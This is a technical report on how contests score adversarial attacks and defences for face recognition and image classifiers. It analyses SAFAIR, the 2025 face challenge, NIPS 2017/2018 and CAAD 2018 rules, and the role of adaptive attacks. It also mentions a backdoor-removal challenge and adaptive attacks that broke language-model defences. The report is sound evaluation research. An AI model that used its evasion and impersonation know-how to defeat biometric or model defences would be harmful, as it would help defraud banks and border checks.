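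Newer standards come closer. A 2024 European specification, outlined in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers attackers who replace the data after the camera captures it. A working draft of an international successor, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), includes samples altered to impersonate a victim (impersonation) or to hide the original characteristics (evasion). Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date for the international standard. Even these standards may not cover a visa applicant who uploads an altered photograph, because nobody has replaced a captured image.

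The arithmetic still works for digital attacks, since a detector of altered images also sorts them into two groups. The standard defines APCER separately for each type of attack, and it compares two systems to show why. One catches every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. The other catches 85% of each type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time. An organiser of a digital contest can do the same by treating each attack method as a type and reporting its APCER separately. If a method can make stronger or weaker alterations, each strength probably needs its own APCER.

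Digital attacks are easier to test than physical ones in one respect, because every detector can receive exactly the same image files. ISO/IEC warn in their standard that another laboratory may not reproduce an error rate for physical attacks, partly because fake fingers and masks vary with how people make and present them. Their other main warning, that error rates for one set of attacks may not apply to another, is at least as important for digital attacks, because an attacker can change software much faster than a mask.

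Organisers also need a rule for images that a detector can't process. In the fingerprint contest, adversarial changes to images of one type of fake print reduced a detector's APCER from 51.7% to zero. Orrù and colleagues attribute the fall to the changes disrupting the detector's processing. The share of images it couldn't process, and so made no decision on, rose from 19% to 33%. LivDet-Face counted an unprocessed attack as a correct rejection and an unprocessed genuine face as an error. That is reasonable if the real system would reject both, but organisers should publish the number of failures alongside APCER.

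APCER also counts every altered image that the detector passes, including those that would not have fooled the recogniser behind it. If a detector misses 10% of impersonation images and the recogniser accepts only a fifth of those, 2% of the attacks succeed. The ISO standard measures this separately as the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impostor attacks that the full system accepts. IAPAR is more useful to a bank or a border agency, but a contest can report it only if it tests the detector and the recogniser together.

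## Scoring recognition systems under attack

Unlike a detector, which only has to flag altered images, a recognition system has to identify the face in both altered and ordinary photographs. A contest for recognition systems therefore has to measure both accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack. For example, a border agency could not use a system that withstood every attack but failed to recognise two in five honest travellers.

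Accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack are hard to combine in one score, because a system that makes many mistakes on clean images has few correct answers for an attacker to change. Some defences also improve robustness but reduce clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, was the most robust of the defences they tested, but it lowered accuracy on clean images. The scoring rule determines how much clean accuracy entrants will give up for robustness.

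### Ranking by the fall in accuracy

SAFAIR 2021 scored a defence by the accuracy it lost under attack, and the smallest loss won:

Δ = A_clean − A_attacked

To choose five finalists, the organisers combined the losses from three standard attacks:

Δ_qualifying = 0.2 Δ_FGSM + 0.4 Δ_BIM + 0.4 Δ_PGD

In SPARTA's example, a model gets every clean image right, but its accuracy falls to 80% under FGSM, 60% under BIM and 20% under PGD. Weighting the losses of 20, 40 and 80 points by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 gives 4 + 16 + 32 = 52. Four-fifths of the weight therefore goes to BIM and PGD, two closely related attacks that take many steps along the model's gradients, while FGSM takes one. Because all three attacks rely on gradients, a defence that only made its gradients useless could have qualified.

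The subtraction causes a bigger problem because it can rank a weak model above a strong one. A model that falls from 95% to 80% loses 15 points, and one that falls from 30% to 20% loses 10. The second model ranks higher, although it is far less accurate on clean images than the first is under attack. A model that gives the same answer for every photograph loses nothing. In SAFAIR's track on facial attributes, such a model might even have fairly high accuracy. If 80% of the test faces had no beard, a model that always answered "no beard" would be 80% accurate before and after any attack.

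The rule also rewards entrants for making their systems worse. Each point of accuracy a model loses on clean images improves its score by a point, as long as its accuracy on altered images stays the same. If an attack is strong enough to reduce every model's accuracy to zero, each model's drop in accuracy equals its clean accuracy, so the model with the lowest clean accuracy wins.

SAFAIR's procedure may have limited the effect of this flaw. In the rules, a defence is something a team applies to an initial model. If all the teams started from the same model, their clean accuracies were probably similar. Measuring every loss from that initial model's accuracy, instead of the defended model's own, would have removed the flaw, because the ranking would then depend only on accuracy under attack.

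The published record doesn't show whether a poor model benefited. The organisers planned to announce the results on 21 June 2021, but the leaderboard on the contest page is empty. The European Commission's project summary on CORDIS, *Strategic programs for advanced research and technology in Europe*, says only that SAFAIR's tools were "validated through a public AI contest". The abstract of a 93-page project report, *Strategic programs for advanced research and technology in Europe (SPARTA)* (2021), says the report covers the contests, but the abstract gives no scores.

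### The 2025 robustness score

In the recognition track of the 2025 challenge, Tremoço and colleagues multiplied two figures:

Robustness score = (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR)

Here, EER is the equal error rate under attack, and ASR is the attack success rate. Team-Roma won with an EER of 25.93% and an ASR of 30.84%, for a score of (1 − 0.2593) × (1 − 0.3084) = 0.5123. Two of its three members, Bunzel and Graner, had placed third at MLSec 2022.

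| Entry | Clean EER | EER under attack | ASR | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.11% | 25.93% | 30.84% | 0.5123 |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.90% | 34.35% | 35.44% | 0.4239 |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.11% | 34.71% | 35.78% | 0.4193 |
| SaeidUCC | 39.24% | 49.62% | 52.50% | 0.2393 |

Multiplying makes it hard to win with a system that is stable but useless. A system that guessed would have an EER of 50%, and if it accepted half of all pairs, half of the attacks would succeed, giving a score of 0.25. SaeidUCC finished slightly below that. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 0.25 to 1, and the winner's score was about a third of the way along it.

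SAFAIR's rule would have ranked the worst system first and the best system last. If 1 − EER is treated as the accuracy, SaeidUCC lost 10.4 points under attack, the two Gradient Ascent entries lost 21.5 and 21.6, and Team-Roma lost 21.8.

Dividing each system's loss by its clean accuracy still favors SaeidUCC, which lost 17%, over Team-Roma, which lost 23%. But guessing gets half the answers right, so SaeidUCC started only 10.8 points above chance, and it lost 96% of that margin. Team-Roma lost 48% of its margin, and the Gradient Ascent entries lost 58% and 59%. Ranking the entries by the share of this margin they lost restores their official order.

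The robustness score also has a weakness, because its two factors overlap. If an organiser pools all the attacked pairs and sets the threshold at their EER, the share of evasion attacks that succeed is the FNMR, the share of impersonation attacks that succeed is the FMR, and both equal the EER. The overall ASR then equals the EER too, so it adds no information and the score becomes (1 − EER)². The published figures are close to this, since each entry's overall ASR is only 1 to 5 points above its EER.

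The formula has no term for clean accuracy, so clean accuracy affects the score only through the other two figures. Using the clean EER in the first factor would give scores of 0.66, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.29, in the same order. The four entries rank identically on clean EER, EER under attack and ASR, so any score that rewards all three would produce the official ranking. The choice of formula didn't affect the 2025 ranking, but it could in a closer contest.

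### Results for each attack

The next table breaks the scores down by attack, with ASR in brackets. It omits Gradient Ascent-1, which scored within about three points of its related entry throughout.

| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid occlusion, evasion | 0.22 (71%) | 0.19 (73%) | 0.26 (54%) |
| Bit changes, evasion | 0.14 (82%) | 0.00 (99.95%) | 0.02 (95%) |
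| PI-FGSM, evasion | 0.52 (41%) | 0.60 (28%) | 0.35 (41%) |
| SI-FGSM, evasion | 0.80 (14%) | 0.67 (21%) | 0.35 (41%) |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 0.74 (20%) | 0.75 (14%) | 0.31 (47%) |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 0.90 (6%) | 0.78 (11%) | 0.31 (47%) |

The leading systems performed fairly well against the two gradient-based methods and badly against the black grid and the bit changes. SaeidUCC, by far the worst recogniser, had the best score on the grid. Its EER rose only from 39% to 43%, because it had little accuracy to lose. Its score of 0.26 was barely better than that of random guessing, which would have come second on the grid and first on the bit changes.

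Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) reports that these simple methods consistently defeated systems that had withstood gradient attacks. This fairly describes the leading entries, but the headline refers to biometrics in general, and the evidence comes from four research entries. The best of them had a clean EER of 4%, so at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it would reject one honest customer in 25 and accept one stranger in 25 without any attack.

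SaeidUCC's result is also poor evidence about its defence, adversarial training. The team's network had a clean EER of 39%, so it could hardly recognise faces at all, and its failure may have had little to do with the defence. Tremoço and colleagues may be right to conclude that the success of adversarial training depends heavily on how a team implements it and which attacks it faces, but this result does little to support that conclusion.

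Team-Roma combined FaceNet with a simple blur that smooths away faint noise. Gradient Ascent first passed each image through a network that restores damaged pictures. Tremoço and colleagues judge the restoration less effective than the blur and suggest that it left some of the attack in place. In their PI-FGSM results, however, Gradient Ascent-0 let through fewer attacks than Team-Roma for both evasion (28% versus 41%) and impersonation (14% versus 20%). Its threshold can't explain both differences, because a threshold that makes evasion harder makes impersonation easier. Under PI-FGSM evasion, its EER rose by 3.8 points from the clean level, compared with 7.6 for Team-Roma, the winner.

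Against PI-FGSM, Gradient Ascent may have had the better defence on top of a weaker recogniser. Team-Roma's FaceNet was pretrained on CASIA-WebFace, a large face dataset, although the challenge paper's abstract states that all models were trained only on the supplied data. Tremoço and colleagues acknowledge that the winner's low clean EER gave it a significant advantage. They would have had to run the same FaceNet without the blur to find out how much the blur contributed.

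The ASR probably also counts ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. Under SI-FGSM evasion, SaeidUCC's EER rose only from 39.2% to 39.8%, yet its reported ASR is 41%, so most of the "successes" were presumably pairs that the system would have got wrong anyway. Under SI-FGSM impersonation, Gradient Ascent-0 had a slightly lower EER than on clean images, so its ASR of 11% may consist almost entirely of ordinary false matches. Publishing the clean error rates at the threshold used for ASR would let readers separate ordinary mistakes from errors caused by the attack.

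Tremoço and colleagues also conclude that evasion is easier than impersonation against every team's system. Part of the difference comes from the grid and the bit changes, which the organisers used only for evasion, so only PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM allow a fair comparison. With those two methods, evasion did more damage to the three systems that worked reasonably well, Team-Roma and both Gradient Ascent entries. Their EERs, which don't depend on a chosen threshold, show the same pattern. But impersonation did slightly more damage to SaeidUCC with both methods.

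### How the overall figures relate to the details

Tremoço and colleagues don't explain how they combined the six attacks into an overall ASR, and the obvious ways of doing so don't reproduce their figure. The table compares three of these. Weighting by count again assumes that the 44,000 evasion attacks and the 220,000 impersonation attacks are each split evenly among their attack methods.

| Entry | Published ASR | Plain average of the six attacks | Weighted by count | Evasion and impersonation weighted equally |
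|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 30.8% | 38.9% | 19.5% | 32.4% |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 35.4% | 41.0% | 19.5% | 33.9% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 35.8% | 41.8% | 19.9% | 34.5% |
| SaeidUCC | 52.5% | 54.2% | 48.8% | 52.4% |

Weighting evasion and impersonation equally comes closest to the published overall ASR, within 1.6 points for every entry, but the estimate is too high for the winner and too low for the others. To match the published figures, evasion would need 46% of the weight for Team-Roma and 54% for Gradient Ascent-0. Unequal numbers of images per method might explain this. The organisers may also have used one threshold for the overall ASR and others for the individual attacks, in which case there may be no set of weights that fits.

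The winner's overall EER of 25.93% is higher than its EER for any single attack, the highest of which is 24.17% for the grid. Unlike an average, a pooled EER can exceed all of the individual EERs. The ten invented pairs from the start of this report show how this can happen. The evasion attack lowered one same-person pair's score from 0.71 to 0.29, and the impersonation attack raised one different-person pair's score from 0.21 to 0.52.

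| Attacks in the data | Threshold where the two error rates are equal | EER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 20% |
| Evasion only | 0.35 | 20% |
| Impersonation only | 0.50 | 20% |
| Both | 0.40 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold compensates for the evasion attack, and raising it compensates for the impersonation attack. When both are present, adjusting the threshold to counter one worsens the errors caused by the other. Pooling several evasion methods against the same different-person pairs could not have this effect, because the pooled EER would lie between the lowest and highest of the separate EERs. The winner's figure therefore suggests that the organisers pooled evasion with impersonation.

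If so, the overall EER is the more realistic figure. A bank has to set one threshold for its system without knowing which attack is coming, while each separate EER is calculated at a threshold chosen for that attack.

The weights can change a useless system's score. If a system rejects every pair, all 44,000 evasion attacks succeed and all 220,000 impersonation attacks fail, so its ASR, weighted by count, is 16.7%. With an EER of 50%, it would score 0.417, almost level with third place. If evasion and impersonation counted equally, its ASR would be 50% and its score 0.25. An organiser who uses this formula should publish the weights and the threshold.

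### Fixing the false match rate

A simpler approach is to fix the false match rate on clean pairs, as in a contest between attackers, and then measure errors on altered images at the resulting threshold. The evasion score is the share of altered same-person pairs that the system still accepts, and the impersonation score is the share of altered different-person pairs that it rejects. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a poor recogniser like SaeidUCC's would probably get a low evasion score, because it would reject most same-person pairs even before anyone altered them.

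Researchers already report results in this form. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), which tests radio interference attacks, compares the FNMR on clean and attacked images at false match rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It also counts the people whose FNMR rose at all, treating each as a successful attack. This count is less useful to an organiser, because a single extra rejected video frame could make an attack successful.

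*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) does not fix the rate in advance. It uses the threshold at the EER, a similarity of 0.448, even though it describes false matches as the greater threat in verification.

The organiser has to set the threshold for the complete submission, including any blurring or restoration, because these steps change the similarity scores. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reports a similar problem in research on altering photographs to protect privacy. Since 2021, many researchers had copied the same four thresholds, meant to give a false match rate of 1%, from earlier papers. The thresholds gave rates close to 1% on aligned and cropped faces, but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs.

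When Parlayıcı and colleagues raised the thresholds, which had been too low, the success rate of one impersonation method fell from 30.2% to 14.1% on the same images. In a defence contest, thresholds that are too low would understate a system's robustness to impersonation and overstate its robustness to evasion.

Their paper also offers a measure that needs no threshold, the average change in similarity. They compared how often the same altered photographs prevented a match after resizing the whole photograph and after aligning and cropping the face. The gap between the two success rates was 2.7 percentage points for the faintest alterations, 22.2 for medium ones and 5.2 for the strongest, while the gap in similarity stayed between 0.028 and 0.037. Success rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for a difference. For the same reason, a fall in accuracy reveals little about a poor system.

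Entrants who submit their own systems could make every change look small on this measure by shrinking the whole similarity scale. Dividing each change by the usual spread of similarities between different people would prevent that. Even then, as Parlayıcı and colleagues point out, a change in similarity can't be converted into an error rate without a threshold. The measure is therefore better suited to explaining results than to choosing a winner.

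### Requiring or rewarding clean accuracy

An organiser can also refuse entries that fall below a minimum clean accuracy. In 2025, a maximum clean EER of 15% would have excluded only SaeidUCC. A limit of 13% would have admitted one Gradient Ascent entry and excluded the other, although the two behaved almost identically and had EERs of 12.90% and 13.11%. A limit also doesn't fix a bad scoring formula. With the 15% limit, SAFAIR's rule would still have ranked Team-Roma last of the three remaining entries, behind two systems with three times its clean EER.

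The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used general photographs, accounted for clean accuracy in its score. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track*, the organisers ran the five best attacks on every image and recorded the smallest change that fooled the model, or zero if the model was already wrong about the clean image. The score was the median of these values over all images.

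A model that gets more than half of the clean images wrong therefore scores zero, however stable it is. Smaller error rates also lower the score. With 100 images, 10 clean errors put the median near the 40th-smallest of the 90 remaining distances, while 40 clean errors put it near the 10th-smallest of 60, so the score then depends on the images that were easiest to attack. A face recognition contest could use the same rule by recording zero for every pair that the system gets wrong before any alteration.

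Some organisers outside face recognition combine the two qualities directly. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), entrants tried to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. The score was the geometric mean of the model's usefulness and its success at suppressing the backdoor, √(usefulness × suppression). For a single task, this ranks entrants in the same order as multiplying the two, and a zero on either makes the score zero. Unlike the 2025 robustness score, this score has a separate term for ordinary performance.

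The Anti-BAD results also include two reference rows, one for a model trained without any backdoor (87.45) and one for the organisers' baseline method (81.15). The winner scored 90.98. The 2025 face challenge had no such rows, so readers can't tell from its scores whether any defence was better than none.

### Reporting both numbers

The organiser can also publish clean accuracy and accuracy under attack side by side. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a defence against attacks that change a face's apparent age, pose or expression, with thresholds set at a false match rate of 1% on clean photographs. The table shows the share of same-person pairs from LFW that a ResNet still accepted.

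| System | Clean | Moderate attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.1% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| DOA, an older defence against glasses and patches | 99.1% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.3% | 50.7% |

DOA made the network slightly more vulnerable to these attacks than it was without a defence, which a ranking of the two defences alone would have hidden. The clean column shows that StyleAT's gain didn't come with a loss of ordinary accuracy on these photographs. The test used 216 pairs, so the difference between 99.1% and 99.5% is a single pair. Shapira and colleagues warn that people also found the faces much harder to recognise under the strongest attack, so some of the failures in the last column may be reasonable.

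If one entry is more accurate on clean images and another is more accurate under attack, the two scores don't determine a winner. An organiser who has to award a prize can announce a minimum clean accuracy, rank the entries that meet it by accuracy under attack at the fixed false match rate, and still publish both scores. A bank that must avoid turning away customers could then choose a different entry from the winner.

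## Running submitted attacks against submitted defences

When entrants supply both the attacks and the defences, the organiser does not have to choose which system to attack or which attacks a defence must face, but every score depends on who else enters. SAFAIR ran five attacks against five defences in its final, naming the 2017 NIPS contest as the model, but published no scores. The evidence on this format therefore comes from contests on general photographs.

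### The NIPS 2017 rules

Kurakin and colleagues received 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. An untargeted attack succeeds if the defence gives any wrong answer, much like evasion in face recognition, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong answer, much like impersonation. The organisers ran all the submitted programs on 5,000 secret images. The attacks could not query the defences, so each attack made one altered version of each image, and every defence received that same version.

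Here Iₖ is image k, yₖ is its correct label, N is the number of images, D is the set of defences and A is the set of attacks. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Score of untargeted attack a = (1 / |D|N) Σ_d Σₖ 1{d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ}

Score of defence d = (1 / |A|N) Σ_a Σₖ 1{d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ}

An attack's score was the share of answers, across all defences, that it made wrong. For a targeted attack, only answers that named the chosen target counted. A defence's score was the share of its own answers that were right, across both targeted and untargeted attacks.

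The organisers divided the images into 50 batches of 100. For each batch, they chose at random whether an attack could change any one pixel by up to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels out of 255. Each attack program received the limit with the batch, and the organisers then trimmed any change that exceeded it, so nobody could gain by breaking the rule. The random draw was fair because all the attacks had the same limits on the same images. However, the scores pool the four limits, so they don't show whether a defence that worked at 4 failed at 16.

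Programs had 500 seconds per batch. An attack that crashed or ran out of time scored nothing for the images it had not finished, and a defence scored nothing for images it failed to label. The organisers also left a defence out of the attack scores if it had failed on any input, so that attackers neither gained nor lost by making a defence crash. They likewise left an attack out of the defence scores if it had failed on any input. The winning defence gave 691,044 correct answers and scored 0.953164, which implies 725,000 answers, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images. The same calculation for the attack scores gives 105 defences. The organisers therefore left out 11 of the 156 attacks and 2 of the 107 defences.

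This rule can discard a strong attack for a trivial reason. The third-placed untargeted attack took a median of 497 seconds per batch, so a short delay on one of its 50 batches would have removed it from every defence's score. An organiser could avoid this by rerunning a batch that times out, or by using the batches the attack finished.

### Average and worst case

After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack and each attack's lowest success rate against any single defence.

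| Entry | Official place | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL, defence | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim, defence | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Stanford & Suns, defence | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes, defence | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline, defence | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| TSAIL, untargeted attack | 1 | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Sangxia, untargeted attack | 2 | 77.7% | 34.1% |

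Ranking defences by their worst result against any single attack would have moved Moraes from 24th place to first. The official winner gave the wrong answer on 88% of images from one attack, but because its score was an average over 145 attacks, this lowered it by only 0.6 points, and the winner led by 3 points. Getting every image from one attack wrong would have lowered a defence's score by at most 0.7 points.

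The averages were also high because many of the attacks were weak. About two-fifths of the submitted attacks were targeted, and Kurakin and colleagues describe these as much weaker than the untargeted ones. The best targeted attack produced its target label only 40% of the time.

The top two attacks were half a point apart on average, but when each was measured against the defence that resisted it most, Sangxia's succeeded two and a half times as often as TSAIL's.

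As with detectors, the worst case is usually closer to the real risk than the average over entrants, because attackers can keep using whichever method works. The average would reflect the risk only if real attackers chose methods in the same proportions as the entrants.

### How the other entrants change the ranking

An invented contest with three defences and three attacks illustrates the effect. The first three result columns give the share of images each defence still gets right, and the brackets show ranks.

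| Defence | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average | Worst case | Average with a near-copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 40% | 90% | 70.0% (1) | 40% (2) | 75.0% (2) |
| Q | 85% | 20% | 99% | 68.0% (2) | 20% (3) | 75.5% (1) |
| R | 60% | 55% | 80% | 65.0% (3) | 55% (1) | 69.0% (3) |

P has the best average score and R has the best worst-case score. Attack C is weak and makes only about 10% of the answers wrong. Suppose another team enters a slightly modified version of C, and P, Q and R score 90%, 98% and 81% against it. Q overtakes P on average, although nobody has learned anything new about either defence. The worst-case ranking doesn't change.

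Near-copies are likely because entrants often start from the same public code. An organiser who averages scores could group attacks that fool the same defences on the same images and count each group once.

Worst-case scores have a different weakness, because they can depend on a single entrant. Without attack B, the worst cases would have been 80% for P, 85% for Q and 60% for R, which reverses the order. The averages would also have given this new order. An organiser can reduce this dependence by adding a few strong attacks of their own.

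### CAAD 2018 and the all-or-nothing rule

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) repeated the 2017 format with a fixed limit of 32 brightness levels and about a fifth of the running time per image. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), whose team won both attack tracks and came third in defence, describe the rules in *CAAD 2018* as nearly identical to those of 2017. But Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, report an important change to the defence score, which counted an image as correct only if the defence classified every attacker's version of it correctly.

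This is stricter than taking the worst single attack, because different attacks can succeed on different images. In the invented contest, R's all-or-nothing score could be anything from 0% to 55% and P's anything from 10% to 40%, depending on how much the failures overlap. The table of attacks and defences therefore doesn't show which would win, so the organiser has to keep the result for each image. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend that researchers testing their own defences score them this way, using the best attack on each image.

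The winning defence, by Xie and colleagues, scored 50.6% against 48 attackers. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored below 10%. Xie and colleagues also applied the rule to the 2017 winner, using the five best attacks from that year. Its accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks. The looser limit must account for part of the low accuracy, since the 2017 contest never allowed more than 16 levels.

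A different type of defence won under the stricter rule. The 2017 winner used a network to clean each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, while the 2018 winner relied mainly on adversarial training. In the 2018 team's tests against the five 2017 attacks, adversarial training alone gave 43.1% accuracy, and adding noise-removing layers inside the network raised this to as much as 49.5%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images, to 65.3% for a similar network, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training.

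All-or-nothing scores also fall as more attackers enter. If a defence withstood each attack on 98% of images and the failures were independent, it would score 90% against five attackers but only 38% against 48. Real attacks often succeed on the same images, so the actual drop would be smaller, but scores from contests with different numbers of attackers aren't comparable.

A team that enters both tracks has a further advantage because it knows one of the attacks in advance. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their attack usually made classifiers predict "jigsaw puzzle". They programmed their defence to return its second-ranked label whenever "jigsaw puzzle" ranked first, and its accuracy against their attack rose from 23.8% to 42.0%. They acknowledge that this was possible only because the defence had "perfect knowledge" of the attack. An organiser can remove the advantage by excluding each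 team's own attack from its defence score.

CAAD's online contest used general photographs, not faces, although the results announcement by its host, GeekPwn (2018), discusses face recognition in phones, airports and door locks. There were also two live contests. In Las Vegas, six teams attacked each other's defences in randomly drawn matches, according to KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018). In Shanghai, one task used a face. The winning team altered a picture of the television host Jiang Changjian so that Amazon's celebrity recognition service identified him as Arnold Schwarzenegger. This task involved no submitted defence. Yicai Global's *Chinese hackers crack Amazon code so that anyone can be Arnold Schwarzenegger* reports that the other two tasks used objects and that the remaining five teams failed after some 90 attempts.

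### Letting attacks query the defences

In the NIPS 2017 contest, attackers had to make general-purpose images that they hoped would fool many unseen defences. The organisers of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, who included Kurakin, considered such images much easier to defend against than attacks on a specific model. They therefore let an attack program send each defence up to 1,000 images for every original photograph. The program received only the defence's answer, with no confidence score.

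The contest also replaced the fixed limit with the median scores described earlier, measured as L2 distances. For each photograph, a defence received the smallest distance at which any of the top five attacks fooled it. If those attacks succeeded at distances of 2.1, 3.0, 1.4, 2.6 and 1.9, the defence received 1.4. The chapter *Adversarial Vision Challenge* gives an attack's score as its median distance over all the photographs and the top five defences. Higher scores were better for defences and lower scores were better for attacks.

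These scores avoid several of the problems with averages. Only the five best attacks count, so copies of a weak attack have no effect. Because the score uses the smallest distance for each image, a defence can't make up for a failure against one attack by doing well against the other four. However, a near-copy of a leading attack could still take one of the five places from a different method.

The median can also hide a defence's failures. If an invisible change could fool a defence on 45 of 100 photographs, the defence might still score well, because the median depends on the photographs in the middle of the range. An attacker who can choose which photograph to submit would pick one of those 45.

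The scores are also circular, because the organisers need to know the best attacks to score the defences and the best defences to score the attacks. During the contest, they kept the two groups of five fixed between evaluation rounds, so an entrant's score could change after a round even if the entry had not. For the final, they started by running all the remaining attacks against all the remaining defences.

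A contest takes much more computation to run when attacks can query the defences. In 2017, the organisers could make each altered image once and send it to every defence, so running all the submitted programs took about 83 million classifications. In 2018, each attack had to start again for every defence. The organisers calculated that 100 attacks, 100 defences, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image would require 2 billion classifications. At 40 milliseconds each, that would take about 925 days on one graphics processor.

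The organisers reduced the running time to at most 82 days by holding elimination rounds. The first round used 10 images and eliminated the lower half of the entries in each track. The second used 20, and further rounds followed until ten attacks and ten defences remained. Even so, the contest had $65,000 worth of donated cloud computing.

Using fewer images in the early rounds saves computation but makes the scores noisier. With 10 images, a 98% confidence interval for a defence's true median runs from the second-smallest distance to the second-largest. With the 500 images of the final, it covers only about the middle tenth of the distances. A very good defence was unlikely to finish in the lower half even on 10 images, so the noise probably affected middling entries more than the eventual winners. But the margins at the top could also be small. On the leaderboard in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018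 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, the two best attacks scored 1.600 and 1.639, close enough that a different set of photographs might have reversed them, while the third scored 2.124.

After the contest, the organisers tested the three winning defences with gradient-based attacks that had full access to the models. Only a small part of the defences' improvement over the baselines remained. The contest had therefore measured resistance to an attacker limited to 1,000 queries, and its results were much weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker with full access to the model.

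### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that someone designs after learning how a particular defence works. The 2017 contest was not set up to include any, because attackers knew nothing about the individual defences. Critics say that results obtained without adaptive attacks overstate how strong a defence is, and later tests of the two leading techniques support this criticism.

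| 2017 defence | Average in the contest | Worst case in the contest | Accuracy against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (1st) | 95.3% | 11.8% | 0%, at a limit of 4 levels |
| iyswim (2nd) | 92.4% | 25.2% | 0%, at a limit of about 8 levels |

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reports the first result in the last column, and Athalye and colleagues report the second. Both teams attacked published versions of the techniques, which may differ from the contest entries. Still, the winning technique failed completely even at a limit of 4, which was the tightest in the contest and so otherwise favoured the defence.

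These attackers had the whole model, and a defender could object that a bank would never hand that over. Athalye and Carlini answer that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and that an attacker can know which defence a system uses without having its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against an attacker with full access also tend to fail against one without it. That is weaker evidence than the zeros in the table, and Kurakin and colleagues maintain that cleaning the image can work in practice when the attacker lacks access. The 2017 results only partly support Kurakin and colleagues, since even an uninformed attack reduced the winner to 11.8%.

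Researchers now usually try adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing, but they still often miss attacks that work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the papers proposing these defences had already included adaptive attacks. Using only known tools, Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended model. They found that previous testers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Twelve of the defence teams accepted the results, and the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they report every defence they initially selected.

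Standard attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that adds decoy categories to a classifier. It kept an accuracy of 58.61% against a standard set of automated attacks, which tended to push images into the decoys. An attack that took the decoys into account reduced the accuracy to 29.52% under the same limit. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can also get past leading defences when the attacker can only send queries. Few researchers have studied this case, although it is the most relevant to a face recognition service.

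*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence meets all the important needs of deployed systems. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it protects poorly against kinds of alteration not used in training. The problem extends beyond images, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke twelve well-known defences for language models.

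Kurakin and colleagues claim only that a contest gives stronger evidence than an author's own tests but weaker evidence than a proof. The study of thirteen defences supports the use of outside attackers, who found weaknesses that the authors' own tests had missed. But those attackers had read the papers and the code. The 2017 attackers were also independent but lacked that information, so a defence's good result against them is weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests.

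An organiser can combine the two advantages by adding a final stage. Once the finalists have submitted their defences, the organiser publishes how each one works, keeps the trained parameters secret, and gives the attackers a few weeks and a limited number of queries. The attackers are then much like someone who knows which product a bank has bought. The organiser scores each defence by its result against the most successful attack on each image. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) does something similar on a small scale by taking the more successful of two adaptive attacks as its main result.

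The extra stage takes a lot of skilled work because each defence needs its own attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well AI systems do it on their own by having them attack published defences. If such systems do well enough, an organiser could run one against every finalist for the same number of hours. A defence would then no longer look strong merely because few people had tried to break it.

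## Turning scores into a ranking

If each entry has a single score, the organiser can rank entries by sorting the scores. Most contests produce several scores per entry, and entries rarely finish in the same order on all of them. The organiser then needs a rule for combining the scores, and every rule discards some information.

| Rule | Used by | What it discards |
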